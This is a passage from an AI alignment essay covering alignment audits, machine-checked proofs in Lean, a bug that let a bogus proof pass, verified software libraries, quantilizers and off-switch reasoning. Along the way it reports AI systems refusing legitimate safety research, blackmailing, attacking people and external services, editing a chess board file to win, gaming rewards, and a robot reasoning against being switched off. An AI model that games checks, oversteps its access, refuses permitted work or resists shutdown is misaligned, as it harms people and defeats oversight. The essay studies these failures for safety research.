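If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, this becomes less reassuring as its abilities improve, and developers will have to rely more on evidence about how it behaves. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it's hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of their raw evidence, so that other scientists can check their judgements as well as their conclusions.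 This would particularly help with training on tests, because outsiders need to know how closely the training data resembled the test to judge how much to discount a score.

### What varied audits have caught

Alignment tests can still be useful. Claude 4 was the first family of models that Anthropic assessed for alignment while still training them. The assessment exposed the blackmail and a greater willingness to follow harmful instructions, so the company changed its safety training. The separate audit revealed that training on similar dilemmas had fixed little else. In earlier rounds of testing, AISI often found models refusing to help with legitimate safety research, but in a later round Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused.

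Some of the most useful discoveries came from evaluations that were not designed to test alignment. AISI's challenge was meant to measure hacking skill. Anthropic found its own four incidents by searching records of past evaluations. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This search found all four incidents and nothing else as serious. Searching at that scale can find behaviour far too rare to appear in a few hundred staged scenarios, though a reviewer from the same family of models may overlook some of the same things.

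Everyday work can also suggest what to test next. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* draws on experience of leaving agents alone for long periods on large, difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. It concedes that this kind of use is unusual and makes misbehaviour more common and more visible. The experience is therefore a poor guide to what the average user will see, but it is useful for finding faults, especially if more people come to use agents this way.

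A failed test is usually more informative than a passed one. Mythos 5 attacked real people in nine of 43 runs, which showed that the model was capable of such conduct and sometimes inclined to it, however it behaved elsewhere. If it had behaved well in all 43, its true rate of attacks could still have been 5 percent, since a model with that rate would get through 43 runs without an attack about 11 percent of the time. More runs would narrow that uncertainty, but only for situations like the one tested. To learn about other situations, evaluators need different scenarios, and they have to avoid using some of these to train the model or to choose between versions of it.

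## Which formal objectives have held under strong optimisation?

Proof checking is a good place to look for a formal objective that holds however hard a system searches, because a mathematical proof covers every case its statement describes and a computer can check each step. An alignment test samples only some situations, so people have to guess about the rest.

### How a proof checker works

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A prize offered in 1908 for a proof drew 621 incorrect attempts in its first year. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking a reviewer found a serious gap, which took Wiles another year to repair. In August 2026, according to Anthropic, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days writing the first complete proof that a computer could check. It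 is 13 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

In Lean, a proof is an object that the computer can inspect. A proof of "A and B" is a pair of proofs, one of A and one of B. A proof of "if X, then Y" is a function that turns any proof of X into a proof of Y. So a function that swaps the halves of a pair proves "if A and B, then B and A". Lean's kernel, the small core program that accepts or rejects proofs, works out what kind of object the function returns and compares it with the kind the statement requires. The kernel would reject a function that returned the pair unswapped.

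Longer proofs combine many such steps, and the kernel applies the same fixed rules to all of them, regardless of who wrote the proof or why. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs an excellent job for language models, because the checker will reject any nonsense they invent and they will have to try again.

Every proof also rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard, including one that allows picking an element from any non-empty collection. A writer can add other axioms, or type "sorry" in place of a missing proof and fill it in later. Lean can list what a finished theorem depends on, so that a reader can check for these. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the final version of Claude's proof won't build unless the theorem depends on exactly the three standard axioms, with no "sorry" anywhere.

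The agents also reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them, and they made mistakes in these reviews. On the last day, one agent approved a lemma that was false as written, and another found a counterexample. If nobody had noticed, the agents would have wasted time trying to prove it, but the kernel would not have accepted a proof.

A checker with even a small error rate would be much less useful. The finished proof contains 29,511 theorems. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake that reviewers had missed, there would be about a 95 percent chance of at least one mistake. A human or AI judge with a fixed error rate also approves more bad work as a search produces more candidates. A sound kernel never approves an invalid proof, so a harder search can only find additional valid proofs.

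### Attacking the checker

This guarantee applies to the kernel, but a proof usually passes through other software too. Claude's agents worked on a platform called Prove2Me, which checks each theorem separately and assumes the other theorems it relies on. Such a system could in principle mark two false statements as proved because each relied on the other. The team therefore recompiled everything outside the platform and then built it as a single project. One outside tool replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel, and nanoda, an independent version of the kernel written in another programming language, also accepted it.

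Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why these precautions matter by presenting a short, bogus proof that Lean marked as correct. The proof exploits a function that extracts part of a string of text. For an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition of the function returns an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Lean could therefore "prove" that an empty string equals a non-empty one, which is a contradiction from which any statement follows.

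The kernel was not at fault. The trick needs an option that trusts compiled code, and using that option adds an axiom to the list of what the theorem depends on. Claude's proof would have failed to build with that axiom. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

Trail of Bits found the bug while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review, so AI systems can already help to find holes in proof software. A system rewarded for making Lean display a tick might learn to exploit such a hole, just as the Qwen team's coding agent learned to download bug fixes. The best defences are to keep the trusted part small, allow only known axioms, and run several independent kernels, since a false proof that one kernel accepts is unlikely to pass the others.

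### Valid and almost unreadable

The kernel doesn't check for clarity or economy, and Claude's proof has little of either. About two in five of the theorem statements in its files repeat a statement in another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in over 300 files. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean, 19 percent of the proof files needed individual repair. Claude's own assessment, which Anthropic reprints, is that the proof isn't readable as mathematics and would break most of the rules for inclusion in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

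Readability here resembles the omitted features that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, which a system gives up when doing so helps raise the score. The proofs are hard to follow partly because Anthropic removed the agents' notes before publishing the files, but the checker also did not reward the agents for writing something that people could learn from. A valid proof is enough if the true objective is to know whether the theorem holds, but validity is only a proxy for a mathematician who wants to understand the theorem or reuse its parts.

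### Proving the right statement

A valid proof is useful only if it proves the intended statement. People wrote just one line of Lean for the Fermat project, which stated the theorem. An outside tool confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the statement in a reference file, and the project also derived Mathlib's own version from it. Because the theorem concerns only whole numbers, addition and powers, a reader can check that line without understanding the other 13 million lines. An odd definition inside the proof could not weaken the result.

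The same safeguard supports the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge and Claude produced in autumn 2026. Nobody can yet explain why the 17.4 million lines of argument work. But Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) points out that Mathlib already contained a reviewed definition of the hypothesis, and that the most common way to get a misleading result past a checker is to prove a slightly different statement. In October 2026, about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (13 percent) that OpenAI released with its mathematics papers didn't state the theorem that the paper claimed, though every one of them could be a valid proof of what it did state.

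Software has no reference library of what each program is for, so somebody has to write a specification. Suppose we require only that a sorting program's output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. If we add that the output must be as long as the input, the program can return a list of zeros. The specification has to state that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. That completes the specification for sorting, but few programs are so easy to describe.

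Even specialists make mistakes when writing formal specifications. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three sets of AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark that asks models to write programs in Lean and prove them correct. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which its developers had accepted. On those entries, a model could earn full marks for a program that does the wrong thing by proving that it meets the specification.

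Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case in which an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe a piece of Anthropic's own software in Lean. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this as a way to find bugs, but say it doesn't establish that the code is correct, since a proof covers only the model and specification someone wrote. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary. But they are right that as proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes the harder part.

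### What 123 verified libraries guarantee

Some properties are worth having in almost any program, and people can specify them once. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 test programs that every input under 64 megabytes leads to a normal exit, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check.

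That covers far more than testing can. The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzz test can try only a negligible share of them. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. However, the guarantee has several limits:

- Larger inputs. Some programs store a length in a counter that returns to zero after about 4 gigabytes. A crash caused by that counter would be consistent with the proof.
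- Other routes into the library. An application may call functions that the test program never touches, or call them with different settings.
- Other machines. The proofs concern compiled code for RISC-V, a type of processor that few laptops or phones use, in a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. The model may differ from the real thing, and a compiler may produce different faults for another processor.
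- Several tasks at once. The test programs do one thing at a time, so the proofs don't cover bugs that appear when two parts of a program change the same data together.
- Wrong answers. An image library that turned every photograph into a black square could pass, and so could one that leaked private data without crashing.

Claude patched some libraries before it could prove anything about them. A patch that made a library reject every input would satisfy the no-crash property, so people also need evidence that the patched library still works. The library's ordinary tests can provide some of that evidence, but they are also proxies.

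Formal verification can have unknown limits, which are harder to allow for than stated ones. The Ethereum Foundation describes an example from SP1 Hypercube, software that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Formal verification had established strong security properties for parts of the software, with some known limitations, but researchers later found gaps that nobody had listed.

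### Winning at chess and Go

Board games also have exact objectives. The rules of chess define checkmate completely, and a computer can recognise it without error. DeepMind's AlphaZero, given only the rules, learned chess by playing against itself, and received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In 2018 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, by 155 wins to 6 in 1,000 games. The objective held under this much optimisation because the score directly measured winning, which was the intended goal.

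Chess also has a standard proxy, the total value of a player's pieces, with 9 points for a queen and 1 for a pawn. A program that maximised piece value would take a pawn even if doing so led to its own checkmate two moves later. AlphaZero often gave up pieces for a better position. The win condition is exact, but other ways of scoring the same game can still favour losing moves.

A program trained on an exact objective can still have weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) trained an attacking program to find them in KataGo, one of the best Go programs. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat the attacker. KataGo's training rewarded the right thing but didn't prepare it for the strange positions its opponent created. In the terms used for CoinRun, this looks more like a failure of ability than a wrong goal.

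The objective also holds only while the player has to obey the rules. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research told language models to beat a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. Some models edited the file that recorded the position of the pieces. AlphaZero could not do this because its only possible actions were legal moves.

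### How far exact checking extends

Most coding tasks have no formal test of success as definitive as checkmate in chess. According to Rogero's summary of the Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon: No Silver Bullet for Coding Agent Rewards* (June 2026), reward hacking becomes more common as coding agents become too capable for verifiers to check their work reliably. Checking code, rather than writing it, may then become the bottleneck. Monitoring agents in training and penalising particular patterns of cheating reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

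The verified libraries suggest that AI can ease part of this bottleneck. Proving that software doesn't crash used to take experts years, and AI now does much of that work. But not crashing means the same thing for a video player and a payroll system, while what users need has to be specified separately for each. A proof could rule out memory errors in the database that failed SpecBench's hidden tests, but it could catch the fault with joined tables only after someone had specified how joined tables should behave.

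The objectives that have held share several properties:

- The formal statement includes everything the user needs from the result. Nobody who wants a true theorem also needs the proof to be short.
- People settled the statement before the search began, and others can read and check it.
- The grader decides every case exactly, without relying on a sample of tests or on a judge who can be persuaded.
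- The system can't alter the grader or its records.
- The result is all that matters, because the work of producing it has no important side effects.

The last condition is easy to overlook. A proof checker doesn't restrict how the prover finds a proof, so an agent that broke into other people's computers for more processing power could still return a valid one. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to do well on a test. A better grader for their answers would have stopped them only if it made the attack useless. Otherwise, something other than the grader would have had to prevent it.

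Few ordinary tasks have all five properties. Developers can reduce the harm from a faulty check, for example with inoculation prompting, but this doesn't fix the check. They can also stop asking a system to find the highest-scoring option.

### Sampling from the top instead of maximising

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes a system that starts from a trusted baseline, which is a probability distribution over actions, perhaps those that competent people would take. The system ranks these actions by a proxy, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution (the top 1% if q = 0.01) and picks an action at random from what is left.

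Let γ(a) be the probability that the baseline takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser does. The quantiliser discards everything outside the top fraction q, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1/q so that they add up to 1. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Let c(a) be the harm that an action does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

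expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the baseline.

If the baseline causes a disaster one time in a million and q is 0.01, the risk is at most one in ten thousand. This bound holds even if the disastrous action has the highest proxy score, and it doesn't require anyone to know which action is disastrous. Taylor also proves that no other method with the same guarantee against every possible kind of harm achieves a higher expected proxy score.

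The earlier example of a limited search had half a million good policies (worth 0.8 each), as many mediocre ones (0.2) and one exploit (−1) with by far the highest proxy score. A quantiliser that starts by choosing among them evenly gives these results:

| Fraction kept (q) | Probability of the exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one in a million | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | two in a million | 0.80 |
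| 0.01 | one in ten thousand | 0.80 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 0.78 |
| 0.000001 | almost 100% | −1.00 |

The earlier search never raised the average above about 0.62. The quantiliser does better because it uses only the ranking, so an exploit in first place counts the same whether its score is 10 or 10,000. Goldilocks' Law, from Marklund and colleagues, shows that some limited amount of search helps, but a quantiliser also provides a figure for the risk.

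The same reasoning applies to best-of-n sampling, which makes any given answer at most n times as likely as it was before selection. Best-of-100 therefore has the same bound as a quantiliser with q = 0.01. The fall in quality that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured is consistent with this bound, because the bound is useful for harms that are very rare before selection, and most of the answers in their experiments were presumably merely disappointing.

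### What a quantiliser costs

A quantiliser is unlikely to choose an action that its baseline almost never produces, however good that action is. If people would think of a brilliant plan once in a billion attempts, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will choose it at most once in ten million. It would be hopeless at finding a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem among random lines of Lean, a task where full maximisation is safe because the checker is exact. Reducing q allows better results but weakens the guarantee by the same factor.

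Repetition also weakens the quantiliser's guarantee. At a risk of one in ten thousand per decision, a system that makes ten thousand decisions could have a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster. If a system quantilises each step of a three-step plan separately with q = 0.01, the three factors of 100 multiply, so a dangerous plan can become a million times as likely as under the baseline. Sampling whole plans from the baseline and then choosing among them is safer, but people are less able to provide a reliable distribution over long plans.

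The hardest requirement to meet is a trusted baseline. If a developer trains a model to imitate people, the bound applies to what the model does, including its mistakes. If the model does something terrible once in a thousand attempts, the bound at q = 0.01 is 10 percent. Imitation can also go wrong because people act on information that the system lacks. For example, if doctors prescribe a powerful drug only after seeing a test result, a system that copies how often they prescribe it without seeing the result could do harm that the doctors never did. To trust that a baseline causes disasters only once in a million attempts, a developer would need millions of trials or some other reason to trust it.

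### Treating the objective as evidence

A system can also allow for the possibility that its designer wrote the wrong objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about the true reward. It assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind, so the written reward is informative about those situations but provides little information about others.

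In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to cross some terrain. The designer writes a reward with only grass and dirt paths in mind, but the robot later meets lava. Because the reward doesn't cover lava, an ordinary maximiser treats it as carrying no penalty and walks straight through it.

Suppose lava is either harmless or does 100 points of damage, the robot initially puts the chance of damage at 10 percent, and going round the lava loses 2 points. The designer considered only situations without lava and would have written the same reward in either case, so the robot learns nothing about lava from it. The expected loss from crossing is still 10 points, so the robot goes round.

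Now suppose the designer did have lava in mind and, if it were dangerous, would forget to penalise it only 1 percent of the time. The missing penalty is then strong evidence that lava is harmless. The probability of danger falls to about 0.1 percent and the expected loss from crossing to about 0.1 points, so the robot takes the short route. The same written reward leads to different behaviour because the robot considers how the designer came to write it. A CoastRunners agent built this way might have treated points for targets as a good guide to progress in a normal race but a poor guide in a lagoon that nobody had thought about.

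An assistance game goes further by keeping the person involved. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The robot does best by watching, asking questions and accepting correction. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on such systems.

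*The Off-Switch Game* (2017) uses the same approach to explain why a robot might let people switch it off. Suppose a robot's plan is worth 10 points with probability 0.8 and −20 points with probability 0.2, and the person knows which value is correct. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 points on average. If the robot waits and the person stops it only when the plan is bad, the average rises to 8 points. The robot leaves the switch alone because the person's decision gives it useful information.

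### When the model of the human is wrong

That incentive depends on what the robot believes about the person. If the robot expects the person to make the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e points. When e is more than a third, waiting is worth less than 4 points, so the robot prefers to act without asking. It may be right to do so if the person really is that unreliable, as a small child might be with a self-driving car. But if the robot merely underestimates the person, it will ignore good advice.

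A more serious failure occurs when the robot's beliefs leave out a possibility that matters. Suppose the plan would ruin something the robot has no concept of, so the robot is certain the plan is worth 10 points. The robot then expects that waiting can only lose it points, and it will treat an attempt to switch it off as a mistake. Ryan Carey made this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), and Arbital makes a related one about a system that has learned everything it can from people and has no further use for their corrections. In both cases, the robot defers only while it expects to learn something.

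More observation may not correct a wrong model of the human. Someone who loses at chess every day may be a weak player trying to win or a strong one losing on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour can't settle which explanation is true, even with a preference for the simplest one. A robot that assumed people always chose what was best for them would watch a gambling addict and become more confident that losing money was the goal. To avoid this error, it would need assumptions about how people make mistakes, which designers would have to supply in advance or find a reliable way for it to learn.
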